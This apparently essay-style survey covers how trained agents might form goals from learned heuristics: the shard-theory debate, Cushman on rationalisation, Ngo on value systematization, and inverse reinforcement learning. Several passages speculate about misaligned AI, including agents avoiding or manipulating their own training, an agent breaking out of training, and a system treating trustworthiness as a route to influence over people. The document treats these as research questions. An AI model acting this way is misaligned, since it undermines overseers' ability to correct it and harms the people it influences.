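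3. The heuristic generator finds ways to achieve those aims.
4. Achieving them tends to win the game.

Ruthenis argued that the goal generator must contain some representation of winning that holds across all games, from which it derives each local aim, because a compressed table of memorised aims would work only on familiar games and the generator also works on new ones. In a new shooting game, for example, the agent might ignore the weapons and scenery, recognise a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and then turn a strategy for such contests into moves.

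The critic found this description close to his own but saw no fixed goal in it. To him, the goal generator looked like a set of shards that use the state of the world model to suggest an aim, because similar aims earned reward before. If everyone in a new game carries a gun and wears red or blue, the agent tries shooting at the other colour and checks whether this seems to bring it closer to winning. Its aim changes from game to game. If the rules are truly new, for example if the winner is whoever stands still for thirty seconds or burns all the guns in a heap, any agent would have to discover them by trying things, because it couldn't work them out from a stored idea of winning.

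Ruthenis asked what practical difference it made whether one called the structure a general goal or a set of cues. The critic's best answer was that two animals, one with the goal of spreading its genes and one that cares about food, safety and its young, could behave in much the same way until a new option appeared. Both would eat, drink, rest, mate, look after their young and run from predators, all of which tend to spread their genes. If they learned they could clone themselves, the first would change its whole way of life, while the second would carry on as usual. The critic added that an agent with several local aims need not be glad to learn that they share a theme. There may be many ways to combine them into one goal, and parts of the agent that cannot agree on one can keep the aims they have.

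Another commenter argued that once a set of shards wins every chess game and crosses every room in the training set, gradient descent has nothing left to correct, so training no longer pushes towards a single goal. It may also take less space to produce "win this game of Go" when a Go board appears than to store the reward function and derive the aim from it. Ruthenis replied that such a set of shards either always steers towards the rewarded outcome, and so acts like an agent with that goal, or falls short somewhere, in which case training will keep changing it. This argument holds if training covers every situation that matters. But two agents that both performed perfectly in training can still behave differently outside it, as the two animals do.

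The kind of agent the critics describe could still recover goals. It might infer that one heuristic was for finding food and another for staying safe, and apply each conclusion in new situations. But it would not merge these goals into one, whereas Ruthenis expects value compilation to do so if it runs to its limit.

### Training cannot reward what an agent never tries

The critics next object that a reward function alone does not determine what an agent will learn to pursue, because the agent's behaviour also affects which rewards it receives. In the simplest example, the CoastRunners boat circles for points and reaches the finishing line so rarely that training has few chances to reward a finish.

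MuZero is a program that learned board games by planning with its own world model. Suppose someone takes a version already trained on chess and gives it a new reward function, which scores 1 when the program sends its king out unprotected into a line of enemy pawns and 0 otherwise. The critic expects the new reward to have no effect. MuZero has learned to protect its king and keep it away from the centre of the board, so it avoids even the positions that lead up to the rewarded one. It never reaches that position in its games or its look-ahead, so it never learns that the move is rewarded.

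Ruthenis accepted the result but denied that it supported the critic's argument, because a program that receives no reward doesn't get better at anything. A useful counterexample would have to be an agent that grows more capable while keeping an aim that training does not reward. He also changed the boat example, because the original game rewarded the boat for hitting objects, which made its circling unsurprising. He instead imagined a version that rewards only winning, and his other variations on the race included realistic ship's controls in place of a keyboard and unusual conditions for victory.

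The critic thought that the goal training produces depends on both the reward function and the learner, so it was a mistake to look for a goal "implied" by the rewards alone. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for sitting has a clear purpose, but the method works mainly because the dog already sits sometimes, likes treats and is willing to try things. The same treats would teach something else to an animal with different habits.

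An agent can therefore match its goals to its rewards either by changing its goals or by staying in situations where its existing goals earn reward. The critic compared this to a known fault in image generators trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. The generator may produce only the few kinds of picture that already pass, rather than learning to make every kind well. Similarly, a lamp-seeking agent that could choose its own corridors might avoid those where the lamp and the exit are apart, and training would never correct its lamp-seeking.

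The critic gave several further examples, in rising order of sophistication:

- A navigating agent has bad luck on the left-hand path at a fork. It now rates that path poorly and turns back whenever it strays there, so it doesn't discover that the path is good.
- A chess program plays schoolchildren in two modes. One rewards only winning, and the other also gives small rewards each turn for keeping the two sides' pieces in balance. The program soon learns to look ahead for ways to avoid checkmate on either side, and never learns to play well in the mode that rewards winning.
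- A chatbot searches the web in English by habit and serves Chinese speakers badly. Their ratings teach the reward model to favour English, and the chatbot learns to steer conversations into English.
- A browsing agent once read that conspiracy theories are dangerous. It leaves any page about them and plans its routes to avoid more, so the gap in its knowledge remains while it becomes expert in everything else.

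The fork and the chess program mostly show agents that fail to improve. The browsing agent comes closer to what Ruthenis asked for, since it grows more capable while protecting a tendency that nobody intended. But all four examples are thought experiments, so they show only that such loops are possible.

### Whether an agent can improve for its own ends

Ruthenis then argued that a training process capable of producing general intelligence must reward creative solutions more than aimless behaviour. Nobody can write a simple function that detects creativity, so the process has to identify creative acts by their usefulness. The only use he could see for them was serving the goal that the rewards reflect. He concluded that a process that builds a strong generator would also direct it towards that goal.

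According to the critic, this overlooks the agent's own reason to become inventive, which is that inventiveness helps it get whatever it currently wants. The skill then carries over to rewarded tasks, much as people use the same problem-solving ability in a classroom and at work. The critic also argued that even if an agent aimed at the rewarded goal receives more reinforcement for its generator than other agents do, the others may still receive enough. A trainer could set a new task every day, each with a different test of success, and reward completed trials with something the learner likes, such as sugar water for a rat or money for an adult. The learner might become very resourceful without adopting any goal that the tasks had in common.

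Ruthenis answered by extending his example of the boat that circles before it wins. Suppose that the boat wants to make its circles more elegant. For either skill, racing or circling, let

ΔQ = quality at the end of the episode − quality at the start.

At best, practice within an episode improves racing and circling equally. But when ΔQ for racing is unusually high, the boat tends to win, and training preserves whatever made the practice effective. An unusually high ΔQ for circling has no such effect. Racing therefore improves from one episode to the next, while circling improves only through practice within each episode. To change this, the boat would have to manipulate its own training, for example by trying harder to win after circling particularly well. Ruthenis doubted that it could do so early enough.

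The comparison assumes that the agent learns across episodes only from the reward at the end. The critic doubted that such a method could ever produce general intelligence, because the agent would learn nothing from its mistakes or from partial success. In *temporal-difference learning*, a common alternative, the agent also learns a function V that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. After each step it adjusts itself according to the error

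δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. When r is zero, δ can still be positive, because the agent has reached a state that it rates more highly. So the agent's own estimates help to decide which behaviour grows stronger. This gives the critic part of what he needs, but V itself learns from rewards, and an estimate that repeatedly promises reward where none arrives should eventually fall.

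Ruthenis said that he had not considered such methods when he wrote the post. He added that he would reconsider his theory, probably in favour of shard theory, if models could quickly learn to improve, within an episode, at things that training does not reward. The critic noted that networks with some form of memory do learn within an episode, sometimes without any training designed to make them do so. That alone doesn't show what Ruthenis asked for, since these networks may improve only at what training rewards.

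### How much of the original claim survived

The critic whose charge of tautology led Ruthenis to his argument from limited memory also objected to his description of training as a search for agents that need no further correction. An agent that stops exploring, systematically avoids rewards or breaks out of training also receives no further correction. More varied training provides more information about what the designers reward, but the agent need not store this information as a goal. It could equally store it in its world model, and could know the exact code of its reward function without caring about the result. The critic added that extreme variety might come too late, after the agent had settled on a proxy, or might unsettle the agent so much that it formed no consistent aims.

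By the end of the exchange, Ruthenis was defending a more limited position. He argued that an agent that learns only from the reward for each episode must either pursue ever closer correlates of the intended goal or stop becoming more capable, because a more powerful generator does more damage when its target is slightly wrong. He said this holds until the agent understands its training well enough to manipulate it. The critic did not disagree with much of this, but he remained sceptical and still saw no argument that the agent would have one fixed goal. The limited position supports the idea that an agent would reliably find a good aim in each new environment, but it leaves open whether the agent would do so by inferring what its old heuristics had in common.

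A different commenter doubted the whole account because choosing every action by calculation takes far more computing than following learned rules, and training usually has much more computing power available than the agent it produces. Ruthenis replied that an agent can combine the two. For example, a person can decide to make coffee as part of a considered plan and leave the muscle movements to habit. A planner can treat any reliable chain of heuristics as a single action, and in his view people act automatically most of the time and use general intelligence for high-level direction.

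Goals, explicit reasoning and heuristics share control in such an agent, and both sides can accept this as a description of people. The commenter agreed with it but denied that the parts form one coherent optimiser, and Ruthenis did not dispute that point about people. They disagree about what ultimately controls the agent. Ruthenis thinks shared control is a stage that training tends to move agents past, while his critics think an agent can stay at that stage and still cope with new situations, using its planner to pursue different aims at different times.

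### Where the two views predict different behaviour

The cloning example suggests an experiment. Suppose designers train an agent to leave corridors by a door, cellars by a staircase and towers by a lift, and reward it each time it gets out. They let it learn, without reward, that pressing a switch also puts it outside. An agent with the single goal of getting out should press the switch the first time it needs to, while an agent with three local aims should keep heading for the door, the stairs or the lift, even though its world model contains the better route. The designers would have to make sure that the switch resembled none of the old exits and that the agent had not learned to seek a familiar sight, such as daylight, for its own sake.

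The shooting game allows a similar test. Both kinds of agent would probably begin by firing at the other team. Once both have learned that standing still wins, the agent that wants to win should stop shooting, while the agent with the local aim of hitting opponents should continue. As in the devaluation experiments with rats, the test has to run without reward.

Researchers could also vary who chooses the training situations. Ruthenis predicts that as training becomes more varied, the aims an agent shows in new environments will move closer to the rewarded outcome. If the critics are right about exploration, that trend should be weaker in an agent that can avoid some of the variety. Researchers could let one agent choose among a thousand mazes and make another run all of them, then compare the two to measure how much of the effect depends on the agent meeting situations it would rather avoid.

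## The view that goals are constructed from habits, not found in them

Ruthenis and his critics disagree about how many goals an agent will recover from its heuristics and whether it will merge them. Fiery Cushman holds that a habit may contain no goal to recover, but that people benefit, on average, from constructing one when they rationalise their actions.

Rational action starts with beliefs and desires and arrives at an action. Rationalisation, in Cushman's sense, starts with an action a person has already taken. The person works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. Cushman argues that people can learn something this way because they often act from instinct, habit and social norms. These don't work by reasoning, but natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped them over a long time, so the actions they produce tend to be useful.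 Cushman accepts that rationalising would do harm if people acted only from sound reasoning or by mistake. For example, someone who wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room gains nothing by deciding that the cookies must be in the living room.

### The infant at the edge

Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. The infant doesn't believe that heights are dangerous and has no desire to avoid falling. After pulling back, it might conclude that heights are dangerous or start wanting to avoid them. Neither would explain why it pulled back. But heights really are dangerous, which is why natural selection favoured the instinct. The belief is also useful in situations where the instinct isn't. For example, it could lead an older child to keep a younger one away from the stairs.

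Cushman writes the process that shaped the instinct as a function,

f(fitness, environment) = policy,

and rationalisation as its inverse,

f⁻¹(policy) = desires, beliefs.

The first function takes as inputs facts about the world, which natural selection responds to without representing them. The second outputs mental states. The infant comes to represent something that had previously affected its behaviour without anyone representing it. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the infant is both the observer and the actor.

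Many beliefs could explain a single action. Someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman answers that people should also weigh how plausible each explanation was beforehand, and animals can't use crossbows. People can also dismiss an action as a mistake, so someone who jumps away from a rubber snake needn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

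The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people learn about their own minds partly by watching what they do, much as they would learn about someone else's. A person who notices their own flushed cheeks and furtive glances concludes that they are falling in love. Bem left open whether such conclusions are usually accurate, but they are about a cause that is supposed to exist already. Cushman revises this theory. He thinks that people often construct a belief or desire that wasn't there before and then really have it, whereas Bem thought that only their opinion of themselves changed. As evidence, Cushman cites experiments in which people, after choosing an object, rate it more highly and choose it more often.

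### What a habit could add

Habits are a harder case than instincts, because people use the same experience to form habits and to reason. Someone who switches on the light by habit has presumably noticed that the switch works the light. Cushman suggests that the habit could still hold extra information if the person has forgotten the facts behind it or never took them in. For example, people often know that they liked a restaurant without remembering what they ate.

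It is less obvious how a habit could improve a person's desires, since someone who habitually eats cake already knew from the first bite that they like it. Cushman answers that habit and planning estimate value differently. In chess, habits form when a win reinforces the moves that led to it, whereas planning has to estimate whether a sequence of moves is likely to end in checkmate. A player's habits may therefore favour a kind of position whose value the player could not have worked out by planning.

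Cushman gives the example of a tennis player who habitually serves and then rushes to the net. She explains to herself that she was trying to win the point quickly while her opponent was off balance. This gives her a new subgoal rather than a new final goal, because she already wanted to win the point. She can now plan for the subgoal, perhaps by choosing a serve that gives her more time to reach the net. This is the closest of Cushman's examples to recovering a goal from a learned heuristic. It shows how an agent that already has goals could add to them, but not how an agent with only heuristics could construct its first one.

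Cushman treats rationalisation as one kind of *representational exchange*, his term for moving information from one mental format to another. For example, most people remember that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to calculate 26 + 52. Remembering is quick but only works for a few sums, while calculating is slower but works for all of them. Someone who can convert between the two can keep common answers ready and still work out new ones. Habits are like remembered answers, and planning with beliefs and desires is like calculating. Rationalising turns a habit into something a person can plan with, and practice turns plans into habits. Cushman doesn't explain how the mind decides what to convert, or which source to believe when a habit and a considered judgement conflict.

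### What the experiments on choice show

Much of the evidence that people adjust their desires to fit their actions comes from free-choice experiments, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate them again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists replicated this many times before Chen and Risen argued that it could happen without any change in preference. Suppose a participant slightly prefers the radio but gives both items a 4. The participant will probably choose the radio and, with more practice with the scale, may give it a 5 the second time. The choice has then revealed a preference that the first rating was too imprecise to show.

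Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by having people choose blindly. Their 21 participants rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to holiday there next year. The researchers then said they were studying subliminal decisions, and showed the participants a published article on the subject to make this convincing. On each trial, only strings of symbols appeared, but participants believed that the names of two destinations had flashed up for two milliseconds, too briefly to see. They pressed a button to choose the left or the right one. The computer then displayed two destinations, with a star above the one on the side the participant had picked. The analysis used the pairs that the participant had initially rated equally, about three-quarters of the total.

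When the participants rated everything again, their ratings had risen for the destinations they thought they had chosen (p < .03) and had not changed for the others. The difference between the two shifts was not significant at the usual threshold (p < .1). In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 participants, the computer openly made the choice and participants pressed a button only to report it. One of these groups also saw the symbol strings, in case the strings' resemblance to censored swearing had given the blind choices more emotional force. Ratings did not shift in either group. In a combined analysis of all three groups, ratings followed the choice only if participants believed they had made it themselves (p < .01).

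Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) had already tested blind choices with young children and capuchin monkeys in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*. Sharot and colleagues report that in that study, both groups' preferences changed after a blind choice but not after an experimenter chose for them.

The effect on adults was small. Dahl and Waltzer (2020), in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, put the rise at 0.08 points on the six-point scale, and Cushman put it at 0.06 in reply. Medical Xpress's *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010) quotes Sharot as saying the effect was much smaller than that of ordinary choices. This suggests Chen and Risen were at least partly right about the older experiments.

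The experiment is good evidence that people can come to like something more because they think they chose it, but not that this helps them make better decisions. The participants pressed the button without any information about the destinations, so someone who came to like Greece more had learned nothing about it. The study also measured only ratings of imaginary holidays. Dahl and Waltzer add that Cushman's definition of rationalisation requires people to invent a belief or desire to explain the change, and that the study didn't record whether participants had done this.

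Cushman replies that psychologists deliberately study random or harmful choices because rationalising them is so clearly a mistake that it is hard to explain in any other way. He adds that sensible people would infer little from such an odd choice, so his theory predicts a small effect. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why has more to learn by asking themselves the reason. This defence is fair, but his main claim still lacks a direct test. Researchers could teach people a useful habit without letting them notice what makes it useful, ask half of them to explain the habit, and then set everyone a task where it doesn't help. If Cushman is right, those who gave an explanation should do better on that task.

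The experiments De Neys (2020) describes in *Rational rationalization and System 2* come somewhat closer to such a test. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is five. Participants first answer as quickly as they can and then have time to think. Good reasoners often give the right answer immediately but struggle to justify it until they have thought about it. Cushman counts this as rationalisation that improves reasoning, because people find an explicit reason for a correct hunch. But the experiments concern beliefs about arithmetic, and De Neys doesn't report whether finding the reason helped anyone with a later problem.

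### Whether people rationalise their habits

In *Means and ends of habitual action*, Berthelette and Kalbach (2020) accept Cushman's account of instincts and norms but doubt that it extends to habits. In their view, a habitual action either suits the circumstances or misfires. If it suits them, it achieves the end for which the person formed the habit. The belief and desire that explain it already existed, so the person doesn't need to invent them. If it misfires, people don't usually try to justify it. A parent who switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room will just say, "I forgot the baby was sleeping." The example of the cake-eater doesn't support Cushman's account either. A person with no reason to stop eating cake has nothing to rationalise, and one who carries on despite good reasons to stop is weak-willed. Philosophers generally regard weak-willed actions as intentional, so this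 would be more than a habit.

Cushman answers that this describes only habits that began as deliberate actions, as when a pianist practises a piece until it needs no thought. Other habits form because the brain stores how rewarding an action has been in a particular situation. These never depended on a belief about what the action would cause.

Which of them is right depends on how the agent acquired the habit. Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice fit Berthelette and Kalbach's description, since they seem to have known what the lever was for before they began to press it by habit. The corridor agent fits Cushman's, since reward strengthened its tendency to step right without requiring it to represent an exit. The objection is therefore stronger for people, who often know roughly what they are doing while a habit forms, than for an artificial agent that starts with no goals.

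Dahl and Waltzer object more generally that people usually have reasons for what they do. Cushman's example was Fijian women who avoid certain seafoods, most of them toxic, while pregnant or nursing. He believed that most of the women did so simply because of a taboo. By rationalising the taboo, a mother could come to believe, correctly, that the food is dangerous, and then decide not to give it to her baby or to anyone who is ill. Dahl and Waltzer point out that, in interviews for the original study, most of the mothers said they already believed the foods were risky. This weakens the example but doesn't refute it, because the mothers could have formed that belief by rationalising the taboo, or someone could have told them. Cushman also denies that widespread reasoning counts against him, since he thinks rationalising makes reasoning better. He compares rationalising to sleep, which improves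 the waking day without taking up most of it.

### Whether invented reasons carry useful information

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, doubt that rationalising mainly serves to extract information from habits and instincts. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road instead of the river, for a mixture of reasons and unreasoned impulses. He explains this to himself by deciding that the river route frightens him, and he comes to fear it. The next day he has both the original impulses and the new fear, so he avoids the river more strongly than the fear alone would explain. When he rationalises this stronger avoidance, his fear grows.

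The argument is easier to assess with symbols. Let h be the strength of the unreasoned impulse and r_t the man's conscious fear on day t. He behaves like someone whose fear is h + r_t. If he then adopts that fear,

r_{t+1} = r_t + h.

With h = 1 and no fear at the start, his fear rises to 1, 2, 3 and so on, although nothing has happened at the river. This happens only if he treats the same impulse as new evidence every day. If he recognised it as the one he had already explained, his fear would stop at h. His total aversion would still be 2h, because the impulse would affect him both directly and through the fear. Value compilation could cause the same double counting, since Ruthenis gives a compiled goal the combined strength of heuristics that may still be active.

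Stanford and colleagues also cite evidence that people adjust factual beliefs to fit their moral views. When researchers changed people's minds about whether the death penalty is morally defensible, those people also changed their minds about how well it deters crime. In the team's own study, participants thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, though nothing else differed. Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalising evolved largely because it makes people more consistent and therefore more predictable, which makes them better partners.

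Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, offer another social explanation. They cite evidence that people rationalise less in private, whereas an audience should make little difference if rationalising were for making better decisions. They also cite a study in which asking participants to justify their decisions made those in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise and those in the United States less likely, so both groups moved towards what their own society would approve of. Altay and Mercier regard rationalisation as unique to humans, which is hard to reconcile with the capuchin results unless the monkeys' preferences changed for some other reason.

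In his response, Cushman distinguishes *self-serving* rationalisation, which makes a person look good and generally makes reasoning worse, from *self-benefitting* rationalisation, which improves it. He leaves open whether they share a mechanism. He accepts that being predictable to others is probably one of the benefits. He now thinks that habits and reasons can each correct the other, and that people should adjust whichever is less reliable. The distinction makes his theory compatible with most of the unfavourable evidence, but harder to test. D'Cruz (2020), in *Rationalization and self-sabotage*, points out that Cushman's claim that rationalising is beneficial on average is an empirical conjecture. Whether it is true depends on how often people extract accurate information and how often they only believe what suits them, and the blind-choice experiments don't measure either.

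### Several values become one

Cushman explains how a single action can lead to a new desire. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) considers agents that already have several values. He defines *value systematization* as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Unlike a new theory, which has to fit the data, a new value has to fit the values the agent already holds. Ngo calls this requirement *conservatism*, and thinks that agents trade it off against simplicity.

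Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them answers where their earlier intuitions were unclear, but also commits them to some conclusions those intuitions opposed. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is good only because it usually increases welfare, and start lying whenever lying is useful. A commenter thought utilitarianism had gone much too far towards simplicity, and compared it to a theory of physics so simple that it makes absurd predictions.

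Ngo worries that AI systems might do this to values that people had been happy with. A system that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over people. Simplifying can also make values narrower, which he calls *value concretization*. If a system values acquiring resources but its later training involves only money, it may end up valuing only money. He admits this is all speculative. He also expects AI systems to need simple values less than people do, because they have more room to store complicated ones.

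One commenter, apparently Ruthenis himself, said he had once sketched a nearly identical model and no longer believed it. He asked why an agent that cared about X, Y and Z for their own sake would start caring about W instead, even if W summed them up neatly. He now thought that agents calculate with broader values while continuing to care about the narrower ones. Suppose that e is a broad state of affairs, such as the condition of the economy, and x is a detailed one, such as how a person's grandmother is doing. The value of the broad state is then

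u′(e) = E[u(x) | e],

the average value of the detailed states that could accompany it, weighted by how likely each is. A person who cares only about her grandmother can therefore have a strong preference about the economy without caring about it for its own sake. On this account, people become attached to the broad value because they forget that it was a shortcut. An ideal agent would not forget. This is a considerable retreat from *Value Formation*, in which the person who had worked out that they wanted a comfortable room stopped caring about the window.

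Ngo replied that the narrower values don't stay the same, because they were never fully defined. Someone who follows several moral rules may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, while also believing that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. The rules don't resolve this conflict, so the person has to revise them to get an answer. The commenter responded that such people do eventually act, so their rules must have relative strengths that determine the result. Ngo thought this only moved the problem to the strengths, since the result would depend heavily on their exact values.

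They then discussed an engineer who cares about a particular gear that drives a piston, but decides on reflection that any gear would do as long as it drove the piston. Ngo regarded this as a change of value. The commenter thought the engineer had never considered swapping the gear and had only learned what the value had been all along. Another commenter similarly argued that people who adopt a simple moral system still have their real values and will probably feel bad when they act against them.

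### What depends on whether a goal is found or made

If a goal was guiding the agent all along, the agent can be wrong about what that goal was. For example, a corridor agent that had been heading for the lamp is wrong if it concludes that it wants the exit, even if nobody could ever tell. If no goal was guiding the agent, it can't be wrong in this way, because there was nothing for its conclusion to match.

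An agent can still construct a bad goal. The infant's belief that heights are dangerous is true or false however it arose. Its desire to avoid heights is neither, but it can help or hinder survival, which is what the instinct evolved for. Cushman judges constructed desires by whether they promote biological fitness, and leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. For a habit learned in training, the corresponding standard is reward, so "reach the exit" is a better goal for the corridor agent than "reach the lamp". But the agent can apply this standard only if it can work out what earned the reward.

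Ngo's agent can check a new value against the ones it already has, but it must also decide how much of those to give up for simplicity. Ngo says that deciding whether there is a correct amount would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet. In chess, as a commenter pointed out, the smaller rules of good play can be correctly summed up as winning the game, but nothing similar settles the matter for a person's values.

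Two different goals constructed from the same instinct can therefore be equally good. Suppose that one infant concludes that heights are dangerous and another comes to want to avoid them. Either goal would explain why the infant pulled back and would keep the infant safe. Years later, on a glass floor over a drop, the first child can learn that the glass is strong and walk across, while the second will still want to stay off it, though neither has misunderstood the instinct. The same applies to Ruthenis's two people with identical feelings about spiders, who ended up with different values because they lived in different countries. At least one of them is mistaken if those feelings already contained a goal, but both may be right if each person made a goal from them.

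The difference also matters to anyone who inspects an AI system before deploying it. An inspector could in principle find a goal that already exists. But Ngo suggests that unfamiliar situations may trigger systematization, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. The inspector would then have to predict which goal the system would construct. Knowing its heuristics would not be enough, because the goal would also depend on how strongly the system favoured simplicity and which situations it met first.

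## Whether behaviour determines the goal behind it

Whether an agent finds a goal in its habits or constructs one from them, it has to work backwards from the behaviour they produce. Many goals can lead to the same action, so the agent needs to know how far its behaviour narrows down the possible goals. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi (2018) define it, concerns the preferences of another agent. An agent can apply the same methods to itself, with the same limits.

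Ng and Russell set out the problem in its modern form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function was useful even to someone who already has a policy, because it often describes behaviour much more compactly. An agent with thousands of heuristics would gain a similarly compact description from a goal that explained them.

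### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent acts optimally and look for every reward function that would make its policy optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that a vector R can list it, and that the agent takes the same action, a₁, everywhere. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and P_a the matrix under some other action a. With γ again as the discount on later rewards, the value of following the policy from each state is

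V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the value of the next state can favour one action over another. The policy is optimal if a₁ leads to next states at least as valuable as any other action would:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where the inequality holds for each state. These are linear inequalities, and they usually leave a whole region of possible rewards. The region always contains R = 0, because every policy is optimal for an agent to which nothing matters. To choose one reward from the region, Ng and Russell suggest the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from inferior ones. This gives a definite answer, but the answer reflects the observer's rule for choosing as well as the agent's behaviour.

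The corridor shows how much the choice can matter. It has four tiles in a row, with the exit on the fourth. The agent always steps right, and the discount is γ = 0.9. Reward A gives +1 for entering the exit. Reward B gives +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, including a step that only hits the wall. From the first tile, the agent's discounted return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 under A, since it enters the exit on its third step, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 under B. The table gives the value of each possible step if the agent always goes right afterwards.

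| Tile | Right, under A | Left, under A | Right, under B | Left, under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 2.71 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Stepping right is the better move on every tile under both reward A and reward B, so the policy of always stepping right is optimal under both. If the designers move the exit to the left-hand end, an agent that maximises A walks left and leaves, while one that maximises B walks right and stays in the corridor.

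An observer who only wants to copy the agent in the same corridors doesn't need to choose between the goals that could explain its behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's true reward. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the inferred preferences must be true if the aim is to understand the agent, but not if they are only a means of imitating it. An agent that recovers a goal to use in new places cannot rely on imitation alone, because it has no good behaviour to imitate there.

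### Changes to a reward that make no difference

Some differences between rewards never affect what an optimal agent does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one example. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Potential shaping adds to the agent's reward the potential of the state it leaves and subtracts the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along a path, the amount subtracted at one step cancels the amount added at the next. The total discounted reward therefore changes only by the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Skalse reports that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies, and that no other addition to the reward does this whatever the dynamics.

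In the corridor, this makes wanting to reach the exit equivalent to disliking every step, though the two motives appear different. If we multiply reward A by 9, then give every tile a potential of −10 and the exit a potential of 0, the reward for an ordinary step becomes −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and the reward for the step through the exit becomes 9 − 10 = −1. An optimal agent with either motive would behave the same way in any layout, including one with the exit on the left, so an agent recovering its goal would do no worse in practice if it picked the wrong one.

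Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the task never ends, but not in the corridor. A bonus of 1 for every step would be worth 10 to an agent that stayed inside forever, more than it could earn by leaving.

### What mistakes reveal

An agent that sometimes errs reveals more about its goal than one that never does, provided the observer knows how its errors depend on that goal. A common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Given the values in the table, an agent with reward A would step right on the three tiles with probabilities of 52, 54 and 55 per cent, and an agent with reward B with probabilities of 78, 61 and 57 per cent. The agent with reward A, which seeks the exit, is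 most likely to err on the first tile, where the exit is furthest away and a wasted step reduces the value least. The agent with reward B is least likely to err there, because a step left just hits the wall, whereas on the other tiles it makes room for an extra step right later.

The *maximum-entropy* version of inverse reinforcement learning builds randomness into the agent's aim. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a standard form in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Its policy is

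π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)].

In this model, the value of an action accounts for the randomness of the agent's later choices. Kang presents a theorem that two rewards produce the same policy under this model if and only if they differ by potential shaping. He credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Scaling the reward now changes the policy, because an agent that cares more about the outcome makes fewer mistakes.

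This ambiguity is much smaller than the one left by optimal behaviour, but the trained corridor agent can't benefit from that because it always steps right, leaving no pattern of errors to study. Its perfect record doesn't favour B either, because if the exit were worth 100 instead of 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward A would step right from the first tile 99.97 per cent of the time.

Even under the maximum-entropy model, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy. For any function ν that assigns a value to each state at each time, exactly one reward produces both the policy and those values. Kang describes how economists single out one reward by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus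 engine, for example, the researcher specifies the cost of replacement in advance and infers everything else relative to it. An agent that knew the reward of one of its actions in every state could do the same, but a bundle of heuristics doesn't provide that information.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to separate the reward from the potential by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Kang shows that, when the dynamics are deterministic and training succeeds completely, the classifier recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Deriving a reward from this requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the available moves connect the states in a suitable way.

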